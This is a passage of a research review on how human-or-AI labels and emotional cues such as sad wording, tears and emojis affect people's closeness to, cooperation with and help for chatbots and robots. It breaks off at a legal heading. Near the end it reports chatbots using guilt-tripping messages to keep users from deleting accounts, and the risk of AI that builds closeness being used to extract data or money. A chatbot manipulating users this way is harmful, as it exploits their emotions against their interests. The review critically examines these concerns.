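*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates what people are told about their partner from who the partner really is. In the study, 492 students in Germany exchanged answers to a series of personal questions with a partner who seemed to be live, because the researchers had added a fake waiting room and random delays. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, some from real students and others from PaLM 2, a Google language model that had invented six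 students and answered as each of them. Afterwards, people showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles.

In the first of two studies, the researchers told all participants that their partner was human. When the questions were emotional, such as one about a most treasured memory, people felt closer to the AI's invented students (4.48) than to the real ones (3.85). In small talk, they felt slightly closer to the real students (4.33 against 3.82), but that difference was not significant. Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to its answers, which revealed more about feelings and relationships.

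The second study used only the emotional questions and added people who thought they were talking to an AI. These are the averages, with the right-hand column worked out from the published group means:

| Who wrote the answers | People told "human" | People told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Real students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

Overall, the human label raised closeness from 3.72 to 4.17 (p = .028, d ≈ 0.25). People also wrote longer answers to a partner they thought was human, averaging 198 words compared with 182.

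The paper's title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". This fits the table, where the AI's lead was about 0.6 under the human label and close to zero under the AI label. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's lead was not significant (p = .155), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight change in the opposite direction to one more than twice as large as the estimate. The evidence for an effect of the label itself is stronger. Even so, people who knew (or thought they knew) that they were talking to an AI also felt closer at the end than at the start.

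A much smaller experiment is closer to Li and colleagues' comparison of Jamie with AI-Bot-002. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots about topics such as work, health and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and thought Sam was more able to feel and act. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier and did not trust either one significantly more.

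Most of the 22 suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction had an effect even though people didn't believe it, which would make it more like a persona than a successful deception. That is plausible, but Sam had both a human name and a claim to be human, so we can't tell from this design which of them mattered. Each person also met both partners, and may have guessed that the researchers expected them to treat a "human" differently. The result conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' nine studies of self-disclosure, which on average found no difference between human and machine partners.

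Feeling close to a partner or disclosing things to them is different from helping them. Someone can tell a chatbot about their childhood because it is a good listener, and benefit from doing so, without doing anything for the chatbot. The only measure in either experiment that resembled giving was a game in which people could send their partner money. Kleinert and colleagues dropped it because 47% sent the maximum, which left little variation to analyse.

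### Labels in games with money

Economists and sociologists have measured more directly how people treat partners labelled as human or AI, by running games played for money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five short games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players, who still received the winnings. The other player made one choice in case the partner decided and another in case ChatGPT did.

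People were less generous and less cooperative towards ChatGPT than towards a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 49% cooperated with ChatGPT and 56% with a person. In a trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a person. When they proposed how to split a sum and the partner could reject the offer, they offered an average of 4.53 to ChatGPT and 4.81 to a person, a d of about 0.2. Making the two choices side by side may have drawn attention to the difference and enlarged it.

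When players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT would decide, the penalty disappeared. Their choices were about as favourable as those of people who knew that their partner was human, even though they expected others to hand decisions over to the AI. This suggests that people may treat a machine as they would a human if nobody tells them it is a machine, even if it doesn't claim to be human.

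In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two members of a group could settle a round by agreeing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person. Players did not know their own labels and could not adjust their behaviour to match, so any difference in treatment had to come from the label.

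Players with the AI label earned 18% less per round than those with the human label (£0.725 against £0.879, d = 0.44). In their opening offers, players with a human label who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Most of the earnings gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion, since "AI" players were part of 83.5% of final agreements and "human" players of 88.2%. I would expect a smaller d for a single decision, because Godazgar and colleagues averaged each person's earnings over ten rounds, which smooths out much of the random variation.

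Players' stinginess toward machines can't be explained entirely by the belief that a machine has no use for money. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, the winnings always went to a person. Godazgar and colleagues told half of their groups that the AI was acting for a person. The gap was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The researchers could not quite rule out a modest difference between the two versions.

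Another explanation is that people expect machines to behave differently from humans. Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and said they cared less about equality when an AI was deciding. Acting on low trust in a partner is a matter of strategy, but caring less about equality is closer to unkindness. Behavior in games where the partner can respond reflects both, so these games are only a rough guide to whether people would console a machine that can do nothing for them.

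The gap also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who each played a single trust game or prisoner's dilemma, with 604 people in the United States who had played earlier. Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a human, and felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine. People in Japan cooperated with both equally and felt much the same about exploiting either. The Japanese data date from 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot, so the contrast may have changed. Li and colleagues recruited native English speakers, who may be more like the American group.

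### When the label stops mattering

People sometimes cooperate as much with an openly artificial partner as with a human one. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Without chat, people cooperated with it in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before each game raised this to 84%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than others did with a human partner, although the difference was borderline significant and faded by the last three of the seven games.

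Cooperating in this game is often the best way to earn points. Each player earned 30 points a round when both cooperated and 17 when both betrayed, while a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 37 for that round. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who never cooperates again after a betrayal, steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 30 = 150 points, and betrayal earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. The AI nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely betrayed first, so cooperating with it carried little risk. Anwar and Georgalos also had no group that played a human without chatting, so their results cannot show that conversation closed a gap in cooperation between human and AI partners.

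In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people had less reason to think about the future because they met a new partner in each of ten rounds. They knew whether each partner was a human or an AI, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with AI agents designed to act fairly about as much as with humans, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperated. A reputation for fairness, but not unconditional niceness, seems able to make up for being a machine.

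*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no detectable difference in contributions to a group between participants who thought a bot was a person and those who knew it was artificial. In groups of three people and one bot, each member decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a shared pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally. Any difference among the 236 participants was smaller than 5 tokens. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had given. They also could not withhold tokens from the bot without withholding them from two other people, which makes this a weak test of how they would treat the bot alone.

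### How much of the gap could a persona close?

None of these experiments compares the same messages from a robot-named chatbot, a persona that people know is software, and a supposed human. So we can only guess how much of the gap a persona closes, though the evidence suggests it closes part of it at most.

Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machines less than humans when the two looked different, but not detectably less when they looked alike, so appearance can change how people see a machine. The researchers doubt that this will make people more generous, because generosity may depend on whether people think a machine's interests count. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which human-like design had no significant effect on empathy. Li and colleagues, however, found that a name and picture caused a fairly small increase in affective empathy.

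Players also treated an AI no better when they knew it represented their partner. Dvorak and colleagues let some partners answer seven questions about their personality, and ChatGPT then decided as a person with those answers would. This differs from giving a chatbot a face and a name, but it suggests that people respond to a machine making the decision, even when they know whom it represents.

Researchers could settle the question by using Li and colleagues' script with three groups. One group would meet AI-Bot-002, one would meet Jamie and know that Jamie is software, and one would be told that Jamie is a person. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the persona, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of labelling Jamie as a person rather than software. Reliably detecting effects of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 530 people.

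The third group would have to be deceived, and so would the users of any product that relied on a false label. A persona needs no deception, since a chatbot can be called Jamie and still say plainly that it is software, as disclosure rules may require. Laban says that the study with Sam "does not advocate for deceiving users", and Kleinert and colleagues warn that people could use AI's ability to build closeness to steal personal data or money. The benefit of the lie also looks modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation in closeness. Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness before they emailed participants the truth, two weeks after data collection ended, so their figure leaves out how people felt when they found out.

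## Do emotional and non-verbal signals raise help in other experiments?

Li and colleagues found that sad wording and emojis both increased comforting, but only sad wording detectably increased willingness to give practical help. Few other researchers have tested whether these cues make people help a chatbot, so most of the other evidence comes from robots. Robot experiments can show whether such signals work in other situations, and whether people act on them when helping takes effort.

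A robot's body lets it tremble, droop or cry out. People can see when it is in trouble, for instance when it is stuck against an obstacle, and someone nearby can fix the problem by hand. A physical robot may also affect people more. *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots* (Hsieh and Cross, 2022) cites research in which people showed more empathy towards a physically present robot than a disembodied one. In many "robot" experiments, though, people only watch a video or look at a photograph, and a photograph with captions is very close to a chatbot.

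### Robots in trouble

In *Robots in Need* (2020), people watched online videos of a robot that was stuck until a person freed it. They were more willing to help the robot if it had acted happy or sad while stuck than if it had stayed neutral. Its behaviour after the rescue made no difference. The happy robot's effect is hard to explain if people help a machine because it seems to suffer. Perhaps any emotion makes a robot seem more alive. The researchers call these results initial, and they measured only what people said they would do.

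*Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić, 2024) tested sad wording on 220 online workers, who saw only a still picture of a robot called Kuri with its words in a caption. Kuri was trying to shop for groceries while its vision kept failing, and it asked for help at each of 24 steps. People clicked yes or no. Each person read a sad version of the story, a funny version, or a neutral version made up of status messages.

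People who read the sad story took longer to refuse for the first time than people who read the status messages. The type of story accounted for about 6% of the variation in when people first refused (p = .002), and the funny story did not differ significantly from the neutral one. But the sad story did not detectably increase the total number of times people agreed to help Kuri. Many people who refused agreed again later, usually after two or three steps, whichever story they were reading.

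Frederiksen and colleagues say that people who read the sad story were 3.29 times as likely to help at every step as people who read the neutral one. But 3.29 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 20% of the neutral group had helped at every step, an odds ratio of 3.29 would imply that about 45% of the sad group did, a little over twice the share.

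The sad story had a clearer effect in their pilot study of 308 people, where refusing ended the session, so helping took more time. At the fifth step, 67% of people with the sad story were still helping, compared with 54% with the funny story and 39% with the neutral one. However, the researchers asked after every step whether people felt sorry for the robot, which may have hinted at the answer they wanted.

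In the main study, the sad story did not increase empathy on a questionnaire afterwards, although sad wording greatly increased it in Li and colleagues' experiment. The questionnaire may partly explain this. Statements such as "I felt for the robot" and reverse-worded statements such as "Seeing the robot in this situation did not affect me" behaved like two separate scales, which can happen when people answer carelessly. The neutral story may also have evoked some sympathy, because it was about a robot that was gradually breaking down.

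Two video experiments from 2023, in which a robot failed at a task and then showed sadness, anger or no emotion, had mixed results. In one, the emotions helped people understand the robot's situation but did not significantly affect their willingness to help. In the other, which presented the robot as a collaborator, sadness made people more willing to help, but they generally preferred to work with the neutral robot and particularly disliked the angry one.

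The heise online news report *Study* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral student at Radboud University in the Netherlands. People shook a robot that either did not react or made pitiful noises and showed other signs of pain. They were willing to shake the unresponsive robot again, but not the one that seemed to suffer. In another version, people could put off a boring task for as long as they kept shaking the robot. Most had no problem shaking the silent robot, but chose the boring task if the robot made miserable noises.

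Doing a boring task to spare a robot is a small sacrifice, while people in the video experiments gave up nothing. The news report gives no sample sizes or averages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Sparing a robot also differs from helping it, since someone may feel guilty about hurting a whimpering robot but feel no duty to repair it. Wieringa, who favours state rules on when robots and chatbots may fake emotions, finds that people feel guiltier about treating a robot badly if it seems to be in pain.

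### Help that takes effort

Li and colleagues suggested that future researchers record practical help instead of asking about it. Robot researchers had already done this. In *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*, Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues counted how many pictures 84 people labelled for a robot.

Each person sat opposite EDDIE, a robot head with an expressive face. In three of the four groups, EDDIE asked how the person was and replied either "me too" or "ok". The fourth group had no small talk. EDDIE then tried to guess a character the person was thinking of. It looked more cheerful as it got closer to the answer and discouraged when it made no progress. For half of the people, the researchers also shifted its face and voice towards the mood the person had reported beforehand.

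After the game, EDDIE announced that the experiment was over. It then asked for help with a tedious job, which was to type the names of everyday objects in up to 80 pictures. People could decline, and the pictures began to repeat after the first 38. These are the average numbers of pictures that people labelled:

| | Face and voice matched the person's mood | Face and voice not matched |
|---|---|---|
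| EDDIE said "me too" | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| EDDIE did not say "me too" | 34.6 | 32.4 |

Hearing "me too" raised the average number of pictures people labelled from about 34 to about 51 (p = .015), while matching the person's mood had no detectable effect. The effect of "me too" was about d = 0.54, calculated from the test statistic, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Of the 41 people who did not hear "me too", 12 labelled nothing.

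The idea came from research on how people help one another. When it is easy to walk away, empathy alone tends not to be enough, and people help more if they also feel similar to the person in need. Kühnlenz and colleagues expected "me too" to create that feeling of similarity. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot confirm it.

Politeness could also explain the results. Of the 43 people who heard "me too", 36 had said they were in a good mood, and many had asked EDDIE how it was. "Me too" is a normal answer to that question, while "ok" is curt. The group with mood matching alone had no such exchange. The cleanest comparison is between "me too" and "ok" without mood matching, where the gap of 16 pictures was not quite significant (p = .086).

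Empathy did not explain who helped. It averaged about 4 out of 5 in every group and was slightly lower (3.94) in the group that helped most. Li and colleagues found something similar for emojis. But three of the four statements that Kühnlenz and colleagues used to measure empathy were about whether EDDIE guessed the right character, so the scores may not reflect sympathy for the robot.

Curiosity may explain some of the help that robots receive. Kühnlenz and colleagues cite outdoor tests in which many of the people who approached a robot that was asking for directions were just curious. They expect this curiosity to fade as robots become familiar. Heyselaar suggested that politeness to computers had faded in the same way.

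### Cooperation is different from help

Hsieh and Cross found no sign that a robot's emotions affected cooperation in the way they had predicted. Their study is a registered report, so reviewers assessed the predictions and methods before the researchers collected the data. This makes it harder to pick the analysis that gives the most striking result.

Sixty people in Glasgow played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against Cozmo, a small toy robot with a screen for a face. In each round, both players chose whether to share coins or keep them. Everyone first played 10 rounds against a robot that showed no emotion, then 15 rounds against a sad robot and 15 against an angry one, in either order. The emotional robots reacted whenever they had shared and the person had not. The sad one sighed and lowered its head, and the angry one banged its arm on the table.

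People shared in 37% of rounds with the unemotional robot, 30% with the sad one and 25% with the angry one. The difference between sad and angry was not significant (p = .058, with the threshold set at .022 to allow for several looks at the data). Hsieh and Cross had predicted that sadness would make cooperative people share more and competitive people share less, and that anger would do the opposite. The test of this prediction was not significant (p = .795). The only clear predictor of sharing was how often people had shared with the unemotional robot.

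People shared less with the emotional robots, but this may be because the unemotional robot always came first. People tended to share less as each game went on, so they may have become more competitive with practice. The researchers had also planned for up to 180 people but stopped at 60 because the predicted effect looked too small to matter. The estimate was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.53. The top of that interval is about as large as the effect of people's own cooperativeness (0.54), so the experiment does not rule out a sizeable effect of emotion.

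Many players did not recognise the emotions. Only 52% described the sad robot as sad and 67% described the angry one as angry, compared with 91% and 98% of people who had watched the same displays on video. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because the video viewers chose from a list while the players used their own words, and the researchers did not accept answers such as "disappointed". Hsieh and Cross also suspect that the players were busy planning their next move. A player doing that can easily miss a drooping head, whereas someone reading a chat will almost certainly see "I feel terrible" or a crying face.

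Even an obvious display of sadness might not have changed the results, because people cooperate in this game partly for their own benefit. A sad face can express disappointment at a betrayal without showing whether the robot will share again. After the first five rounds, the robot copied the person's previous choice. The theory that Hsieh and Cross tested also predicts that competitive people will treat sadness as a weakness to exploit.

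Hsieh and Cross gave people a reason to pity the robots by telling them that the losing robot's memory would be erased. But people's own scores determined their chances of winning a £20 voucher, so kindness to the robot competed with self-interest. In contrast, someone who helps a stuck robot, or a chatbot with a dusty server, gives up a little time, and the machine cannot punish a refusal.

Emotions seem to increase cooperation when they reveal a partner's intentions. Hsieh and Cross cite experiments in which people cooperated more with virtual characters that showed joy after both players cooperated and guilt after acting selfishly themselves. These emotions suggest that the character will cooperate again, which is useful to know in a game. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues also supports separating generosity to machines from strategic cooperation with them. Hsieh and Cross's result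 is therefore weak evidence about whether people would comfort a sad chatbot.

### Words and bodily signals

EDDIE's words affected how much people helped, but matching their mood through its face and voice apparently did not. A virtual reality experiment had a similar result, although it did not measure help. In *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each had four short conversations with a virtual counsellor that used a language model. In two of the conversations, the counsellor's wording was attentive: it reflected what the person had said and acknowledged its emotional meaning. In the other two, the wording was neutral and professional. The counsellor also copied the person's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching in half of the conversations.

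Attentive wording raised people's ratings of the counsellor's empathy from about 44 to 51 (p = .013), while mimicry raised them from about 46 to 49 (p = .273). The ratings measured how empathic the counsellor seemed, not how much empathy people felt for it. The two effects are only about 1.2 standard errors apart, so the experiment does not show that wording matters more. Mimicry was also at a disadvantage because it began two to four seconds late, and the counsellor had little to copy from people who rarely smiled or tilted their heads.

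Both experiments tested signals that mirrored the user's mood. Signals of the machine's own distress may work better. Yasuhara and Takehara (2023), in *Robots with tears can convey enhanced sadness and elicit support intentions*, added tears to photographs of four robots. In the first of two studies, 50 students in Japan rated how sad each robot was. The tears raised the average rating from below 50 to 77 out of 100.

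In the second study, 56 students saw the same photographs with a short story in which the robot would either be dismantled the next day or leave the family it lived with because its rental had ended. Students agreed more strongly with statements such as "I would offer support to this robot" when it had tears (d = 1.05). The story was the same with and without tears, so the difference must come from the tears. Adding tears in this way is much like adding a crying emoji to a message, though the students didn't have to do anything for the robots.

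The d of 1.05 is not comparable with the 0.58 for emojis and comforting in Li and colleagues' experiment. Each student rated both versions, so the calculation leaves out differences in generosity between students, which usually makes d larger. If students' ratings of the two versions correlated at .8, the comparable figure would be 1.05 × √(2 × (1 − .8)), or about 0.66. Students who saw the same robot with and without tears could also easily guess what the researchers expected.

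In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a treasure-hunting game on a tablet alongside a small robot called Misty. Misty ran into a problem four times, such as losing its camera connection, and either asked the child for help or said that it would guess. It described the problem either neutrally or emotionally, for example by saying "This makes me so scared" with a matching voice and eyes.

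Almost every child who was asked gave Misty a hint about the game at least once (92% when it was emotional and 100% when it was neutral). Because a plain request was already enough, emotion could not increase this kind of help. Some children also gave emotional help, such as telling Misty to take a deep breath (about 48% when it was emotional and 24% when it was neutral). This second difference was not significant, but the study had only about 25 children in each group and would have needed about 60 in each to detect a gap of that size reliably.

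Before the game, the emotional Misty had shown the children that it dealt with problems by taking a deep breath. Some children may have been repeating this rather than responding to its fear. The comfort scores in Li and colleagues' experiment have a similar problem, because sad wording suggests a comforting reply.

At the end, Misty asked every child to fetch its charging pad from another table. Neither the emotional language nor the earlier requests for help detectably affected whether the children fetched it, though older children were more likely to.

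The clearest effects were on how children felt about Misty. On a scale from 0 to 3, they trusted it more if it had asked for help (2.72 against 2.43, p = .010). When Misty was emotional, they also felt closer to it if it had asked for help than if it had only described its feelings (2.56 against 2.06, p = .011). When it was neutral, asking made no difference to closeness. Flanagan and colleagues compare the emotional robot that never asked for help to a person who constantly complains without asking for support. Li and colleagues' chatbot also talked at length about its troubles, and adults might have responded differently if it had then clearly asked for help.

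### Ranking the signals

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined the results of experiments that varied robots' social cues. Their search ended in May 2020 and included chatbots and voice assistants as well as physical robots. They estimated how strongly each type of cue affected trust and social presence, the sense of being with another social being. The effects are correlations (r), for which .1 is conventionally small, .3 medium and .5 large:

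| Type of cue | Effect on social presence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Face, such as eye gaze | .69 | .17 to .28 |
| Movement | .24 to .30 | .20 to .31 |
| Voice | .16 | .13 |
| Language | .12 | .22 |
| Appearance | .07 to .08 | .10 to .12 |
| Other, such as touch | .45 | .08 to .34 |

A range appears where some experimenters reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure counts those results as zero, and the higher figure leaves them out.

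Faces have the largest effect on social presence, but that estimate comes from a single study of 24 people. Movement is a safer choice for the largest effect, since its estimate combines three or four studies, though these had at most 230 people in total. The order changes for trust, where language has about as much effect as movement. This makes it hard to rank the cues in a single order, as Lombard and Xu do when they put faces and gestures above language. Appearance has the smallest effect on social presence and close to the smallest on trust.

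A cue's effect on trust or social presence may be a poor guide to its effect on help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the effect of emojis on perceived anthropomorphism was a poor guide to their effect on help. Xu and colleagues also excluded five articles that measured behaviour, such as how people allocated resources, which is closer to helping than rating trust is.

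## Who gains when people help chatbots, and what are the risks?

A chatbot probably gains nothing from kindness, but people and companies can. The company gets corrections that improve its product, and someone working alongside the chatbot gets better results. If a chatbot collects donations for refugees, the refugees benefit. The helper may also gain by learning something or feeling better.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, cite projects designed to benefit the helper. In one, people corrected a robot's English to improve their vocabulary. In another, people wrote supportive messages to a bot that displayed symptoms of depression, with the aim of becoming more willing to seek support themselves.

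The robotics researcher Michio Okada turned this idea into a design principle. His "weak robots" have deliberate shortcomings, so they need people's help. The Sociable Trash Box asks people to help it collect rubbish, and iBones struggles to hand out packets of tissues. People seemed happy to help these robots, but according to Zhu and colleagues, nobody had tested whether helping benefited the helpers.

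### Does helping a chatbot make people feel better?

Zhu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the experiment with Jamie, ran that test with 295 people and a text chatbot called Chati. Chati said it was developing a messaging app and asked people five questions, such as what they liked about the app they used most. Like the helpers, a control group of 36 filled in questionnaires about their phone habits, but Chati never asked them for help. Everyone rated their positive feelings, negative feelings, self-esteem and loneliness on seven-point scales before and after.

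The researchers also varied how Chati treated its helpers. They started from self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they feel competent, free to choose and connected to others:

- **Competence.** Chati explained why it was asking each question and how it would use the answer, or it only said thank you.
- **Autonomy.** Chati told people that they could skip the questions, or it simply told them that it needed their help.
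- **Relatedness.** Chati first chatted for five minutes about music and films, often sharing the person's tastes, or the person filled in another questionnaire instead.

Together with the control group, this made nine groups of 30 to 36 people. The table shows the average change in each rating:

| Group | People | Positive feelings | Negative feelings | Self-esteem | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
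| Did not help | 36 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Helped (all) | 259 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.47 |
| Chati explained and gave feedback | 127 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.63 |
| Chati only said thank you | 132 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.32 |
| Free to skip | 131 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.11 | −0.62 |
| Not free to skip | 128 | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| Friendly chat first | 128 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.41 |
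| No friendly chat | 131 | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.53 |

Loneliness was the only one of the four measures on which helpers and non-helpers differed significantly (p < .05, d ≈ 0.36). The test statistic reported for loneliness would normally give p = .10 in groups of this size, but it is probably a copying error, because the averages and standard deviations put the gap at two standard errors or more. The gap in positive feelings was just as wide but not significant (p = .10). With only 36 people in the control group, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Helpers' positive feelings stayed level while the control group's fell, perhaps because filling in questionnaires is dull.

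It is hard to know whether helping caused the drop in loneliness, because the helpers had a conversation partner that showed interest in their opinions and the control group did not. A chat about messaging apps might have made people feel less lonely even if it had not been described as helping.

The researchers also dropped 93 people who declined to help, about a quarter of those Chati asked. Nobody in the control group could decline, so the experiment compared willing helpers with a mixture of willing and unwilling people. Dropping the 93 could also have inflated the benefit of being free to refuse. Most of them probably came from the groups that could skip the questions, so those groups would have kept only people who wanted to take part, while the other groups kept some reluctant ones.

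The feedback made a clearer difference. People who heard how their answers would be used became less lonely and felt better than those whom Chati only thanked, and this comparison doesn't depend on the small control group. But some of the feedback was flattery. Chati told both people who checked their phones immediately and people who didn't that users like them were hard to find.

The friendly chat, the closest thing in this experiment to a human-like cue, brought no measurable benefit. But Zhu and colleagues took the "before" ratings after the chat, so any lift it gave people was already in their starting scores. They also found a three-way interaction in positive feelings (p < .05). People who had chatted with Chati and then got neither a choice nor feedback felt worse afterwards than people who had the same treatment without the chat. Zhu and colleagues suggest the chat raised expectations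 that Chati then failed to meet. This result needs repeating with more than about 30 people per group, but it is a warning for companion apps, which build closeness before asking users for things.

### The advice to designers

Li and colleagues recommend that a chatbot in need of help have a human name, a photo and an apologetic tone. They also recommend that it talk like a partner, with phrases such as "I could use your input here", and admit when it is uncertain. Because human-like design can lead to over-reliance, meaning that people trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, they suggest that the chatbot show little emotion during the work and more afterwards, when it needs correction or feedback.

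Their experiment roughly followed this timetable, since the chatbot voiced feelings only after the labelling was over. That supports the second half of the advice, at least for comforting, but the evidence for practical help is much weaker.

The study provides no evidence for the first half, about holding back emotion to limit over-reliance. No group used a chatbot that was emotional during the work, and Li and colleagues name over-reliance as a risk but don't measure it. Counting how often people accepted the chatbot's suggestions on the eight pictures it got wrong in the labelling task could have provided a rough measure. But few people would label an owl as a cat because a chatbot suggested it, so a useful test would need harder pictures.

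We also don't know whether sad wording produces better corrections. Someone who feels sorry for a chatbot might label its data more carefully, or might be too lenient about its mistakes. For example, they might kindly answer its apology with "We all make mistakes," which is not useful feedback.

Plain requests also work quite well. About three-quarters of people answered Chati's questions when it showed no sadness, and nearly every child in the experiment with the robot Misty gave it a hint when it asked in a neutral tone. So a designer who wants corrections could try asking for them, explaining what they are for and reporting what changed, before using a crying face. In Chati's case, that approach also left the helpers feeling better.

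Li and colleagues also propose that a companion chatbot could express sadness so that users can enjoy comforting it. They base this on the benefits of giving support. Zhu and colleagues, however, did not test comforting, and they list emotional support for an AI among the kinds of help that still need study.

Zhu and colleagues also advise against having a chatbot invent a need, because users who find out may lose trust and feel worse. They prefer "Reciprocal AI", in which a system asks for help with things it cannot do well. They say deliberate weakness may suit a language-learning robot, but not a system that helps doctors make decisions. By that standard, the dusty server room in Li and colleagues' experiment was acceptable as an experimental device, but both it and Chati's messaging app would be bad features in a product.

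### The case against displayed feelings

The main objection to emotional cues is that they can get effort, attention or money out of people who would not otherwise give it. The cues can work even on people who know the machine is software, as everyone who met Jamie knew.

Marieke Wieringa's experiments showed that people will do a boring task to spare a whimpering robot. In the 1990s, children had to feed a Tamagotchi, a virtual pet, to stop it from dying, and Wieringa worries that a company could build a robot that users must pay to feed, heise online reports. Chatbots may already use guilt in a similar way to keep people's attention. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied people's accounts of compulsive chatbot use. According to Neuroscience News, the design choices they blame include "guilt-tripping" messages that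 appear when users try to delete their accounts.

One reply is that people enjoy being moved by things they know are not real, as they do at the cinema. This is a good defence of a sad character in a story, but a weaker one of a sad chatbot whose messages include requests to stay longer or spend money, because film audiences don't face such requests.

Wieringa opposes a complete ban on robots and chatbots faking emotions because a displayed feeling can serve the user or prevent harm. A robot that shows emotion could help people in therapy process their experiences, and a few whimpers might discourage people from kicking delivery robots, which happens repeatedly in the United States. Li and colleagues mention rehearsing difficult conversations, where a chatbot that showed no feelings would be poor practice. Wieringa and colleagues therefore propose that governments regulate whether and when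 a robot or chatbot may fake emotions.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to chatbots using the first person at all. In an interview with Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she called it "the original sin of chatbots", because a machine that says "I" implies that somebody is there. Li and colleagues, by contrast, advise that a chatbot should say "I could use your input here". Their experiment cannot settle the disagreement, since all eight versions used the same first-person story.

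Sherry Turkle worries on her website that people will come to think "pretend empathy is empathy enough". By pretend empathy she means the feelings that chatbots appear to have for users, whereas the experiments with Jamie were about the empathy that users feel for chatbots. Turkle connects the two through toys such as Tamagotchis and Furbies, from which people learned that "we love what we nurture". That fits the finding by Tanibe and colleagues that people who imagined repairing a robot thought it more capable of pleasure. If caring for a machine makes it seem more alive, a chatbot that asks for comfort may deepen the bond that Turkle warns about.

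It also means the same result can look good or bad. Zhu and colleagues see a benefit when people feel less lonely after helping Chati. Turkle would presumably ask whether people should feel less lonely after talking to something that cannot care about them, and whether they will make less effort to see other people. A 15-to-20-minute experiment cannot answer that.

Turkle's evidence comes from interviews rather than experiments. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) describes parents whose children were convinced that a person was inside the computer or phone. Such interviews can show that this confusion exists, but not how common it is or whether chatbots caused it. They are far from enough to support Turkle's description of the bonds as an "existential" risk.

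### Do people become attached or addicted?

Researchers disagree about whether these bonds amount to attachment or addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. Under the review's strict definitions, someone who is attached to a chatbot wants to stay close to it, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated from it. Addiction involves losing control, neglecting other parts of life or carrying on despite real harm. Impram and colleagues concluded that the studies showed meaningful connections but did not establish attachment or addiction.

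That finding reflects only on the studies, since weak research would fail to demonstrate an addiction even if it existed. The review's original search logs did not survive, and its 12 studies are not a complete set. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, also found the evidence thin. Of 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI, Yan rated 16 as lower-value evidence and six as moderate. Shen and colleagues describe three types of addiction, involving role-play, companionship and endless questions, but they rely on people's own accounts, which cannot show how many users are affected.

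Dolan also mentions a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, especially if they tended to see the AI as human-like. This is only a correlation, but it suggests human-like cues could be riskier for some people than the averages imply.

The manipulation objection does not depend on the outcome of this debate, because a user can pay once to feed a sad robot and regret it without being attached or addicted.

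### What the law requires

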